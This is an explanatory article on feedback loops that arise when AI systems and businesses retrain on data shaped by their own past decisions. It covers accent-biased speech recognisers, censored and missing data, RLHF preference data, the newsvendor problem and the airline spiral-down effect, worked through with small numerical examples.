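# Feedback loops when AI systems learn only from the users they already serve

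## How a system comes to learn only from its present users

Many AI systems learn from the people who use them. A developer releases a speech recogniser, a recommender or a chatbot, records how people use and rate it, and trains the next version on those records. A policy is the rule or model that decides what to offer, whom to accept or what to answer. The retraining loop is the cycle in which a developer deploys a policy, collects data while it is in use, and fits the next policy to those data.

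The records come only from people who use the system or try to. People who tried the product, found it useless and left add no further records, those the system turned away add very few, and those who never came add none. The next version may serve such people worse than the last, which gives more of them a reason to leave. The same problem arose earlier in operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions, because shop tills recorded sales but not the customers who found an empty shelf.

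### One turn of the loop

The usual example is a speech recogniser that works well for most people and badly for speakers of a minority accent. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes how minority speakers can get discouraged by the extra errors and stop using the product. Their speech then drops out of the data, and the retrained recogniser may make even more errors on the minority speakers who are left.

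An invented example shows why retraining has this effect. Suppose 1,000 people use the recogniser, 900 with the majority accent and 100 with the minority accent. The developer has two candidate versions and, as is usual, picks the one with the lower average error over the users in the data. Version A gets 5% of majority speakers' requests wrong and 30% of minority speakers'. Version B, which fits the majority accent more closely, gets 4% and 40% wrong. A's average error over the 1,000 users is very slightly lower, so the developer deploys A.

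Now suppose that each group loses users at a rate equal to its error rate (a rule that Hashimoto and colleagues use as an example), and that nobody new joins. Then 855 of the 900 majority speakers and 70 of the 100 minority speakers stay. The developer collects data from these 925 people and chooses again.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Error for majority speakers | 5% | 4% |
| Error for minority speakers | 30% | 40% |
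| Average over the first 1,000 users | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Average over the 925 who stay | 6.9% | 6.7% |

This time B wins. The developer has applied the same sensible criterion twice, and the average error among current users has fallen at each step, first from 7.5% to 6.9% when the unhappy users left (with no change to the recogniser), then to 6.7% with the new version. Meanwhile, the error for minority speakers has risen from 30% to 40%. Full-population risk, the average error over everyone the system could serve, has also risen, from 7.5% to 7.6% if the original thousand are the population. The developer has little chance of noticing because, as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, the recogniser now receives speech only from the people who remain.

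Real users can fall somewhere between staying and leaving. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects at four sites in the United States. Half of them (49.8%) listed giving up on the technology among the ways they cope when a recogniser fails. This is not a departure rate, since the sample was not random and everyone in it still used voice technology regularly. Many also change how they talk. At the three sites where participants were asked about this in detail, 71% slow down and 73% speak louder, and one participant on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it". A developer can therefore have recordings of a current user without having any of how that person normally speaks.

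### Where the data go missing

Statisticians describe missing data in two ways, by how much of the record survives and by why the rest is gone.

Censoring and truncation differ in how much information about a case remains in the data. A censored value is known only up to a limit. *Distorted correlations among censored data* (Barchard and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a five-year study of marriage. For a participant who is still single at the end, the researcher knows only that the time to marriage is at least five years. Under truncation, the whole case is missing. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of an electricity company that starts monitoring its transformers in 1980. Units that failed before then have no row in the data, and the analyst may not even know how many there were.

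The important case is data missing not at random, where the chance that a value is missing depends on information the analyst doesn't have, such as the value itself. For example, if the patients who feel worst in a drug trial stop coming to appointments, the missing symptom scores will be mostly bad ones, and the average of the remaining scores will make the drug look better than it is. The milder case is confusingly called "missing at random". *Propensity score analysis with missing data using a multi-task neural network* defines it as the case where the chance that a value is missing depends only on information the analyst does have. If older patients skip more visits for reasons unrelated to their symptoms, and everyone's age is on file, the analyst can allow for it.

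In the retraining loop data can go missing at three points, and the kind of gap differs from one to the next.

Some speech is missing because people don't use the recogniser. A person who never installed it is truncated, meaning that the data contain no record of them. A person who quit after a month is also truncated from the next round on, although the developer may still hold that month's recordings. Because people quit over errors, these data are also missing not at random, and the speech that the recogniser would have handled worst is the most likely to be absent.

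Data also go missing when a person takes part but nobody records the outcome. A speaker who gives up and types the message instead leaves a recording but no evidence of the correct transcript. Lending is a clearer example, because a bank has a form from every applicant but learns about repayment only from those it accepted (the problem of selective labels). The missing outcomes are missing at random if the bank based its decisions only on the form, but not if a loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression that was related to repayment. Some outcomes are censored instead of missing entirely. When a shop sells out, for example, it knows only that demand was at least as large as sales.

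Finally, feedback covers only the responses that users are shown. Suppose the recogniser offers two transcripts and the speaker taps the better one. If both are wrong, the tap records which was less wrong, and the developer gets no judgement of the correct transcript because it never appeared. This is truncation again, this time of answers, and the policy itself causes it, because responses that the current model rarely produces rarely come up for comparison. It also resembles censoring, because the tap implies that the best possible answer is at least as good as the chosen one, but not how much better it might be.

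### Coverage, and why more data can't replace it

A data set has coverage if every relevant kind of person, case or response has some chance of appearing in it. Without coverage, the choice of training method matters little. Hashimoto and colleagues note that once a group has almost no chance of appearing in the sample, no algorithm can control the error for that group.

A large data set will include a group only if some of its members supply data. If the group makes up a share α of the people who supply data, then *n* recordings contain about *n*α from that group, which is none if α is zero, however large *n* is. If α is one in a thousand, a million recordings include about a thousand from the group, and ten million include about ten thousand, which may well be enough to learn the accent.

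Even when α is above zero, a larger sample doesn't change the weighting. If the example had 92,500 remaining users instead of 925, in the same mix, the averages would be the same and the developer would still pick version B. A larger sample of present users only gives a more exact estimate of how well the system does for them.

Coverage can also fail when data are missing at random in the technical sense. For example, a bank may refuse every applicant below a fixed credit score. Whether an applicant's repayment data are missing then depends only on the score, which the bank has on file, so the data meet the definition. But the bank has no repayment records for anyone below the cutoff, so it has to extrapolate from people above it.

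Speech recognition gives some idea of how much quantity alone helps in practice. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers on eight collections of accented English. The recognisers were released between 2021 and 2025, when developers relied on ever larger models and training sets. The study measured word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken, and compared a standard accent in each collection with the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 points (Irish English against Southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese English against mainstream US English), and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight collections. A large collection can contain little accented speech. The widely used VoxPopuli collection has 1,800 transcribed hours, of which 29 are accented English.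 These results give reason to doubt that scale alone closes the gap. But the study compared products from different makers, which also differ in design, so it did not test whether any one recogniser got worse by retraining on its own users.

### Learning from comparisons

Chatbots go round the loop in a somewhat different way, because there is usually no correct transcript to learn from. Developers rely instead on people's judgements of which answer is better. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of a textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In outline it goes like this:

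1. The language model produces two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A person marks the better one. The developer stores the prompt, the responses and the choice as preference data.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.
4. The developer adjusts the language model, which is the policy here, so that it produces responses with higher scores.

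Then the cycle can start again with the new version. Developers prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the model they are currently training. Lambert notes that they use the term loosely and include responses from closely related models.

The third step needs a way to turn choices into scores, and most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response *i* a hidden strength *p*, always positive, and sets the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* at

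$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad \text{where } p_i = e^{r_i}.$$

The *r* values are the scores. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time; a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of

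$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

over all the comparisons in the data. A pair in which the chosen response already leads by a point adds 0.31 to the sum before averaging. A pair in which it trails by a point adds 1.31, so the fitting works hardest on the pairs that the model has the wrong way round.

This sum has one term for each recorded comparison and no other terms. The reward model can still score a response that nobody saw, but it bases the score on the response's resemblance to ones that people did judge. If people compare formal answers only with other formal answers, and casual ones only with casual ones, the recorded choices don't determine whether the best casual answer is better than the best formal one. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen.

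When a user leaves a chatbot, its developer does not always lose a source of training feedback. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Many products also ask users to pick between two responses or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Depending on the product, the company may train on those clicks or only use them to compare models. If it trains on them, the same feedback loop forms as with the speech recogniser.

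Outsiders can seldom check which of these is happening. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that the data sets open to analysis typically contain prompts, responses, a label for the preferred response and often a timestamp, but often lack detailed logs of how tasks were assigned. According to the paper, the usual method assumes that there is a stable probability of preferring one response to another, and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. If so, enough labels will average out the noise. But if the people who left would have chosen differently from those who stayed, more labels from those who stayed will only give a more precise estimate of their own preferences.

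### Loops that change the people

So far in the example, people's accents and tastes have stayed the same, and only their presence in the data has changed. Other feedback loops change the people themselves, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the process that a system's decision feeds back into.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
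|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only on the loans it granted |
| Individual | What the person is actually like | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system can measure about the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
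| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Loss of participants corresponds to the sampling loop, and loss of outcomes corresponds to the ML model loop. The table has no row for responses that nobody sees. They fit best under the ML model loop, because in both cases the policy determines what gets into the training set.

The sampling and ML model loops make the data set less representative of the world without changing the world itself. If the developer had records of everybody, the distortion would disappear. Complete records wouldn't fix the individual and outcome loops in that way, because they would accurately describe people or loans that the system had already changed.

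To a company, a change in its users' tastes can look identical to a change in which users stay. Suppose a news service finds that its readers' average interest in politics rises every month. Its recommendations may have made readers keener on politics, or the readers who were bored by politics may have cancelled. Both would produce the same monthly average, so only someone who followed the same readers over time, including those who cancelled, could tell which had happened.

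Several loops can also run at once. Pagan and colleagues show that a single lending policy can set off all five. The Gulf Coast speaker with the "white voice" is in a strategic feature loop, which they label adversarial, because the speaker changes their voice for the recogniser but still talks the same way at home. If that speaker tires of performing and goes back to typing, the sampling loop takes over.

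## Mathematical models of unseen demand

The loop is easiest to follow in a shop, where only a quantity is missing from the data. Operations researchers study it through the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders *q* newspapers each morning without knowing that day's demand, *D*. Leftover papers are worthless. The seller records only sales, min(*D*, *q*), the smaller of demand and the order. If some papers are left over, sales equal demand. If the papers sell out, demand is censored, meaning the seller knows only that it was at least *q*.

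The best order depends on two costs. Let *c*<sub>u</sub> be the cost of being one paper short, which is mostly lost profit, and *c*<sub>o</sub> the cost of having one left over. Adding a paper to an order of *q* saves *c*<sub>u</sub> if demand turns out to be larger than *q* and wastes *c*<sub>o</sub> if it doesn't. The seller should keep adding papers until the expected saving no longer exceeds the expected waste, which happens at the order *q*\* where

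$$P(D \le q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o} = \rho.$$

The fraction *ρ* is the critical ratio. If a lost sale costs 60 cents and an unsold paper 40 cents, *ρ* is 0.6 and the best order is the 60th percentile of demand. Demand exceeds that order on two days in five, so even a seller who always places the best order regularly can't observe the full demand.

All this assumes that the seller knows how demand is distributed. In practice, the seller estimates it from past sales, which depend on past orders, and then uses the estimate to choose the next order. The long-run outcome depends a good deal on the estimator.

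### A seller who gets stuck

Suppose the seller treats sales as demand, and each round orders the 60th percentile of the previous round's sales. Each round lasts long enough that luck hardly matters. Demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, so small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The best order is 91.6, the 60th percentile of demand.

The seller starts at 50. Demand falls below 50 on 39% of days, and on the other 61% the seller sells exactly 50. The 60th percentile of sales is therefore 50, and the seller orders 50 again. The general rule is

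$$q_{t+1} = \min(q_t,\, q^*).$$

A seller whose first order is too high reaches the optimum after one round, but one whose first order is too low keeps ordering the same amount and never learns that it is too low. At the costs above, an order of 50 loses an average of $40.65 a day in missed sales and leftovers, compared with $36.65 at the optimum.

Short rounds make the problem worse. A day's sales can't exceed the order, so this rule can lower the order but never raise it. A seller who has found the optimal order will cut it after a slow week and won't be able to restore it under this rule, even after a busy week.

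### A seller whose orders collapse

A second seller knows that demand is exponentially distributed and needs to estimate only its mean. The best order is *k* times the mean, where *k* = −ln(1 − *ρ*), or 0.916 when the critical ratio *ρ* is 0.6. The seller estimates the mean as average sales in the latest round.

This seller begins with the right order, 91.6. Average sales at an order of *q* are 100(1 − e<sup>−*q*/100</sup>), which is 60 for this order. The seller concludes that average demand is 60 and orders 0.916 × 60, or 55.0. With the smaller order, more demand goes unrecorded, so the next estimate is even lower.

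| Round | Order | Average sales | Days sold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 40% |
| 2 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 58% |
| 3 | 38.8 | 32.1 | 68% |
| 4 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 74% |
| 5 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 79% |

The orders tend to zero. The seller planned to sell out on 40% of days, so the last column should be worrying, but a till that stores only sales totals doesn't record those figures.

With a critical ratio of 0.9, the same method doesn't collapse. Orders settle near 199, against an optimum of 230, and they do so from any starting order above zero. The dividing line is easy to find. Average sales are always less than the order, because some days are slow. The next order is *k* times average sales, so if *k* is 1 or less, each order is smaller than the last and there is no positive fixed point where the fall could stop. If *k* is above 1, a very small order will grow, because the seller sells out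 almost every day, average sales nearly equal the order, and the next order is almost *k* times as large. Setting −ln(1 − *ρ*) = 1 gives the threshold

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632.$$

The seller's orders collapse unless a missed sale costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an unsold paper. These examples and the threshold are direct calculations, not results from a published study, and the figure of 0.632 holds only for exponential demand. Airlines have seen a similar spiral in their forecasts, involving fares instead of stock.

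Both sellers mistake sales for demand, but with different results. With a critical ratio of 0.9 and a starting order of 50, the first seller would stay stuck for good, while the second would climb most of the way to the optimum. At a ratio of 0.6 and starting from the right order, the first seller would stay there, while the second would lose everything.

People seem to have the same tendency even without a formula. *Observation Bias*, a laboratory study of the newsvendor problem, found that participants generally ordered less when demand was censored, for both high-margin and low-margin products. For low-margin products, this partly offset their habit of ordering too much.

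Short-sightedness alone does not explain the collapse. *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* considers sellers who know the general form of demand but not its parameters, and who account for censoring when they update their beliefs. Over a long horizon, such sellers can do well by placing whichever order looks cheapest each day, without considering what they might learn from it.

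### When past sales determine the best order

Now give the seller unlimited records and the best possible statistics, but no assumption about the shape of demand. The records settle how often demand falls below any level up to the largest order ever placed, *q*<sub>max</sub>. Beyond that level they contain nothing. Apart from one boundary case, past sales determine the best order if and only if

$$P(D < q_{\max}) \ge \rho.$$

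If the condition holds, demand reaches its *ρ* quantile at or below *q*<sub>max</sub>, where the seller can see it. If it fails, the best order is at least *q*<sub>max</sub>, but the hidden demand might be just above that level or far beyond it. These two possibilities produce identical sales but call for different orders. In the boundary case, the seller already knows that demand can't exceed *q*<sub>max</sub> and should order exactly that amount. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) note in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* that more censored records don't help, because distributions with different unobserved tails remain indistinguishable.

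A seller can check the condition by counting in the log how often anything was left over on days with the largest order. The first seller above, ordering 50, has leftovers on only 39% of days and needs 60%, so its data are inadequate and no method could find the optimum without assuming a shape for demand. The second seller had adequate data in the first round, since an order of 91.6 covers demand on exactly 60% of days, but lost the optimum by averaging.

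How much can the missing information cost? Suppose a seller has never ordered more than 50, has leftovers on a share *W* = 0.39 of days, and knows that demand never exceeds *M* = 300. With costs of 60 and 40 cents, an order of *a* loses at most 0.4(*a* − 50) dollars a day relative to the optimum if the hidden demand is barely above 50, and 0.21(300 − *a*) if it is all at 300. The order that makes the larger of these losses as small as possible is the one that makes them equal:

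$$a = q_{\max} + \frac{\rho - W}{1 - W}\,(M - q_{\max}).$$

Here the formula gives 136 papers, with a possible loss of about $34 a day. The seller can't guarantee a smaller loss, and another ten years of orders of 50 wouldn't change that. One policy that Kumar and Mouchtaki evaluate uses this formula when the records show too few days with leftovers.

When unsold stock carries over from one period to the next, past data must cover the demand levels that matter to the best stocking policy. In *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) count, for each demand level, how many past records had enough stock to show whether demand exceeded it. They then weight the levels by how often the best policy would stock beyond them. The resulting effective sample size can be tiny even for a huge data set if few records are informative about a level the best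 policy needs. The seller doesn't need data on levels the best policy never reaches.

### What censored records are worth

The theorem assumes unlimited data. Kumar and Mouchtaki use worst-case regret to measure the value of a limited number of records. This is the average extra cost, compared with a seller who knows the demand distribution, under the distribution least favourable to the method. They scale demand to lie between 0 and 1 and make the two unit costs add up to 1. In the results below, the critical ratio is 0.8, and most past orders were at a single level, but on a few days the seller ordered 1, enough to see demand in full.

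They first examine the rule that traps the first seller, applied to all past sales pooled together. If past orders were at 0.7, adding censored records can make this rule perform worse, because they outweigh the few days on which the seller saw demand in full. As censored records accumulate, the regret converges to the same level regardless of how many full observations the seller began with.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard correction for censored data, does better. It treats a sold-out day as evidence that demand exceeded sales, and shares that day's weight among the days with larger sales. Kumar and Mouchtaki give an example with sales of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where the seller sold out on the days with 0.3 and 0.7. Each day starts with a weight of 1/5. The estimator splits the 0.3 day's weight equally among the three days with larger sales, giving each 4/15, then moves the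 0.7 day's entire 4/15 to the 0.9 day. The final weights are 3/15 on 0.1, 4/15 on 0.5 and 8/15 on 0.9. At a critical ratio of one half, the seller should therefore order 0.9, whereas treating sales as demand would lead to an order of 0.5.

Even so, without any full observations, this method's worst-case regret stops falling after a few tens of records and stays well above zero. With 100 records and past orders at 0.7, replacing one censored record with a full one cuts the regret by about 20%, and replacing five cuts it to a third of its original level. Five full records and 95 censored ones give about the same guarantee as 100 records with past orders at 0.9, which would mean holding nearly 30% more stock every day.

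Kumar and Mouchtaki also designed new policies by searching a broad class of decision rules for the one with the smallest worst-case regret. The table compares these policies with Kaplan–Meier for 50 records and past orders at 0.8.

| Full observations among the 50 | Worst-case regret, Kaplan–Meier | Reduction from the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.026 | 58% |
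| 5 | 0.017 | 40% |

With five full observations, the new policy's regret is only 5.3% above the lowest that any method could guarantee if all 50 were full. So censored records help a lot when combined with a few complete ones, but alone they soon stop adding anything. These guarantees are for the worst possible demand, however, and a shop with ordinary demand might lose much less from censoring and gain less from the extra observations.

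A seller who records only sales can use neither Kaplan–Meier nor a recent method that requires just sales and stock levels. The recent method has almost the same worst-case regret as Kaplan–Meier, which also requires a record of which days sold out.

### Hidden reasons and changing demand

The models so far assume that the size of a past order is unrelated to that day's demand. In practice, managers stock up when they expect a busy day, and often nobody records why. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) illustrates the effect with an item whose demand is either zero or one. The log records a demand of zero on 20% of days, a demand of one on another 20%, and nothing on the remaining 60%, when the shelf was empty.

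If the hidden days resemble the others, demand is zero half the time. But if the manager left the shelf empty for reasons related to demand, the hidden days may be different. Chen and colleagues limit this difference with a number, Γ, the largest allowed ratio between the odds of zero demand on hidden days and on visible ones. At Γ = 11, a generous allowance, the overall chance of zero demand could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. In their example, placing an order costs 0.30, a leftover unit 0.20 and a missed sale 0.80. The shop should therefore order if the chance of zero demand is 25% but not if it is 75%, and the wrong choice in either case costs an extra 0.25 on average.

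This log would have met the earlier condition, since on some days the shop had enough stock to observe any possible level of demand. The log covers the full range of demand, but we can't tell how often each level occurs, because the days on which demand was visible may not be typical. The data are missing not at random, and collecting more of the same records won't fix this. To choose a value for Γ, the shop needs outside knowledge or some days on which it can check the true demand.

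Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning When to Restart* that even when demand changes, and a small order may hide its growth, a seller can keep total regret to the same order of magnitude as if demand were fully visible. If demand changes *S* times in *T* periods, regret grows at most in proportion to √(*ST* log *T*), and no method can beat √(*ST*) in general, even with full demand data. For a fixed number of changes, four times as many periods bring roughly twice the total regret, so the average regret per period falls by about half.

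Their algorithm gets this result by starting with the largest possible order and keeping a list of orders that could still be optimal. Each period it places the largest order on the list, so that the sales data can also be used to evaluate every smaller order, and then removes those that have proved too large. It also compares recent sales with older ones, and if the pattern of demand has changed, it discards the old data and returns to the largest possible order. It can't detect changes in demand that occur entirely above the current order, but these don't affect the best order as long as it is below that level. The guarantee applies to the rate at which regret grows, and the seller still pays for surplus stock at the start and after every restart. It doesn't cover a seller who is unwilling to order extra stock to learn about demand.

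### From shops to AI systems

The closest parallel in AI is a usage limit. Suppose a chatbot company allows free users 20 messages a day. For each person, its log records the number of messages they wanted to send or 20, whichever is smaller, so the limit corresponds to the order. If 95% of users stop before they reach the limit, the company can work out the best limit from the log for any critical ratio up to 0.95. If 60% reach it, the company cannot tell from the log whether those users wanted one more message or two hundred. Older records may help, for instance if the company once allowed 100 messages a day and demand has not changed since.

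Providers can use a log of satisfied requests to work out how much to offer only if they have offered enough in the past. Measuring unmet need requires having offered even more. A newsvendor with leftovers on 60% of days may know the best order but not how many customers go without a paper on the other 40%. To measure all the unmet demand, the seller must at some point have had enough stock to meet it.

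The analogy is looser when the missing thing is a kind of service instead of an amount. Newspaper demand is a single number, so a seller who orders 100 copies can also observe any demand below 100. Languages, accents and subjects can't be ranked this way. A company whose speech recogniser serves more speakers of one accent learns little about how many speakers of another would use it, so it would need some coverage of each. If a company also launches first in the countries where it expects the most interest, and doesn't keep its forecasts, its log has the same weakness as the one with the empty shelf.

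A shopkeeper can see an empty shelf, but an AI company may not know when it has failed to meet demand. A recogniser or chatbot usually returns some answer to everyone, and a useless answer can look like a satisfied request in the log. The critical ratio is also harder to estimate, because the company has to put a price on failing someone, and that person may lose much more than the company does.

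The biggest difference from the AI case is that newsvendor models assume demand tomorrow doesn't depend on whether the shelf was empty today, so a seller who finally orders enough will find all the old demand still there. People whom an AI system has served badly may have left for good, in which case the company's past choices have reduced demand itself as well as the company's record of it.

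## Mathematical models of the spiral-down effect

In the newspaper examples, the seller's orders changed only the record of demand, not demand itself. Airlines have a harder problem because a passenger who would pay the full fare will often take a discount if one is on sale, so full-fare sales depend on how many discount tickets the airline offers. An airline that ignores this can set off the spiral-down effect, a repeated fall in forecasts, decisions and revenue caused by fitting a wrong model to data shaped by past decisions.

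The standard mathematical treatment is *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006). They had outlined it in a conference paper with the same title (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004).

### Two fares for the same seats

Suppose a flight has identical seats, sold at either a high fare *f*<sub>1</sub> or a low fare *f*<sub>2</sub>. The airline sells at the low fare until only *L* seats are left, then sells only at the high fare. *L* is called the protection level. If it is too low, discount passengers take seats that late-booking business travellers would have bought at the high fare, and if it is too high, the plane takes off with empty seats that would have sold at the low fare.

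Littlewood's rule, which K. Littlewood published in 1972, balances these two risks. By holding back one more seat, the airline gives up a certain *f*<sub>2</sub> and gets *f*<sub>1</sub> if high-fare demand, *D*<sub>1</sub>, turns out to be larger than *L*. It should keep adding seats as long as *f*<sub>1</sub> times the probability of that is more than *f*<sub>2</sub>, so the best level *L*\* satisfies

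$$P(D_1 \le L^*) = 1 - \frac{f_2}{f_1} = \rho.$$

This is the same critical ratio as in the newsvendor problem, since protecting one seat too few costs *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> and protecting one too many costs *f*<sub>2</sub>. With fares of 400 and 100, the airline should protect enough seats to cover the 75th percentile of high-fare demand. With fares of 1 and 0.7, it should cover only the 30th percentile, because a low-fare sale earns 70% as much as a high-fare one.

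The rule assumes that each customer wants only one of the two fares and that the low-fare customers book first. For a long time, airlines made the first assumption roughly true by attaching conditions to cheap tickets, such as a Saturday-night stay, that business travellers disliked.

### How flexible customers pull the forecast down

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt's model has three types of customer: those who buy only high-fare tickets, those who buy only low-fare tickets, and flexible customers, who buy the low fare whenever it is open and the high fare otherwise. If the airline opens more low-fare seats, more flexible customers buy them, and high-fare sales fall. The airline then lowers its forecast of high-fare demand, Littlewood's rule gives a lower protection level, and the next flight has even more low-fare seats.

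*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis based on the 2006 paper, gives a small example. A plane has 60 seats and two fares, 400 and 100. Every flight attracts 50 flexible customers, who buy the low fare if it is available and otherwise pay 400, so the airline should never offer low-fare seats. On the first flight, it protects all 60 seats for the high fare and sells 50. It infers that high-fare demand is 50 and protects only 50 seats on the next flight. Ten customers then buy the ten low-fare seats, and only 40 pay 400. From then on, the airline protects a number of seats equal to the 75th percentile of all the high-fare sales it has recorded.

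| Flights | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Until the protection level reaches zero, high-fare sales are ten below it, because the plane has ten more seats than customers. The airline takes the ten empty seats as evidence that it protected too many seats. The protection level falls more slowly over time because each new, lower sales figure has to make up three quarters of the record before the 75th percentile moves. Even so, the airline's revenue ends up at a quarter of its original level, although its customers' willingness to pay never changed.

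### Why complete records don't prevent it

The demand data in this example are uncensored, because the plane never sells out and the airline records every customer. The mistake is in the model, which treats high-fare demand as fixed. Kleywegt and colleagues point out that "demand for class-1 tickets" isn't well defined, because what people buy depends on what else is available. In this example, that demand is 50 if the airline offers no cheap seats and zero if it offers 50 cheap seats.

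Demand for a ticket can depend on which other tickets are on sale. *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 2001) gives an example in which an airline sells an unrestricted ticket for $800, a ticket for $500 that passengers must book 21 days ahead, and a ticket for $450 that also requires a Saturday-night stay. If only the $800 ticket is on sale, 30% of customers buy it. Adding the $450 ticket doesn't change that figure, because those customers can't meet its conditions. Adding the $500 ticket cuts it to 10%, because some business travellers can book 21 days ahead. Even if the airline corrected its records perfectly for sold-out flights, it would still have two different figures for demand at $800, so it would also need to know which tickets had been on sale.

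Kleywegt and colleagues compare four cases, which separate this problem from censoring.

| Customers | What the airline records | Does the protection level affect the demand it observes? |
|---|---|---|
| Each wants one fare only | Every request | No |
| Each wants one fare only | Sales | Yes, through censoring |
| Some are flexible | Every request | Yes, through switching |
| Some are flexible | Sales | Yes, through both |

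### An example with random demand

Their numerical example belongs to the last of these cases. The plane has 100 seats and the fares are 1 and 0.7. The airline believes that an average of 75 low-fare customers book first, followed by 75 high-fare customers. In fact, an average of 50 low-fare customers book first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who want only the high fare. The number of customers in each group varies at random from flight to flight.

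The airline's model gives a protection level of 70, the 30th percentile of a demand distribution with a mean of 75. The true optimum is 95. At that level, low-fare customers take the five low-fare seats before anyone else arrives, so all the flexible customers must pay the high fare, and high-fare demand averages 100.

By direct calculation from these arrival rates, a level of 70 brings in about 91 per flight (in units of the high fare), not far below the 96.5 at the optimum. But the airline keeps updating the level from its high-fare sales. It starts at 100 and uses stochastic approximation, a method that adjusts the level up or down after each flight. In ten simulated runs of 2,000 flights, the level spiralled down towards zero, the worst possible value. Revenue there is about 71, so the airline would have earned much more by keeping its wrong model and ignoring the data.

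Kleywegt and colleagues blame this fall on the error in how the airline models flexible customers, but in this example the use of sales figures seems to cause most of it. Once the cheap seats have gone, high-fare sales can't exceed the protection level, so the airline can't tell from its records that the level was too low. If it had instead counted every high-fare request, including those that came after the plane was full, it would have observed an average demand of 100. Littlewood's rule would then have lowered the protection level from 100 to 95 and kept it there. The 60-seat example is therefore better evidence that a wrong model of behaviour can cause a spiral by itself.

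### Where the levels settle

None of this depends on poor forecasting. The 2006 model assumes a forecasting method that would find the right distribution if the observed demand settled down. The trouble is that the distribution itself moves with the protection level. Write *G*(*L*, *x*) for the probability that observed high-fare demand is at most *x* on a flight with protection level *L*. If demand varies smoothly, the levels can settle only at a fixed point *L*\* where

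$$G(L^*, L^*) = \rho.$$

When the airline protects *L*\* seats, it produces data from which Littlewood's rule gives *L*\* again. This condition doesn't involve revenue, so a fixed point can be good or terrible. In the 60-seat example, the airline ends up protecting no seats and forecasting no high-fare demand, and the forecast is exactly right because everyone buys the low fare.

Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2012) proved a more general version of this result in *Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty*. They considered problems in which the decision is a quantile of an estimated distribution, as it is for airlines and newspaper sellers. They gave conditions under which the process converges and showed that, in the limit, the model can appear to agree with the data while the decisions are arbitrarily bad. An airline therefore can't rule out a spiral by checking that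 its forecasts match its bookings.

### When levels hold steady or rise

If all customers are flexible and their number is fixed, the outcome depends on whether they would fill the plane. On the 60-seat plane, the protection level spirals down with 50 customers. With 60 customers, high-fare sales always equal the protection level, so the airline keeps whatever level it started with. With 70 customers, the level rises if the airline records every request. For example, if it protects 40 seats, 20 customers take the cheap ones and the other 50 request the high fare, so the airline protects more. The level keeps rising until no cheap seats are left, which is the best outcome for the airline. If the airline records only sales, however, it sees 40 high-fare sales and keeps protecting 40 seats, like the newspaper seller who kept ordering 50 copies.

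With random demand, the ratio of the fares matters too. Suppose observed high-fare demand is, on average, equal to the number of seats protected, and the airline bases each new level on its average observation so far. Eijken sets out two results from the 2006 paper for this case:

- If the observations follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the level falls without limit when the low fare is more than half the high fare, and rises without limit when it is less than half.
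- If they follow an exponential distribution, the level falls to zero when the low fare is more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the high fare.

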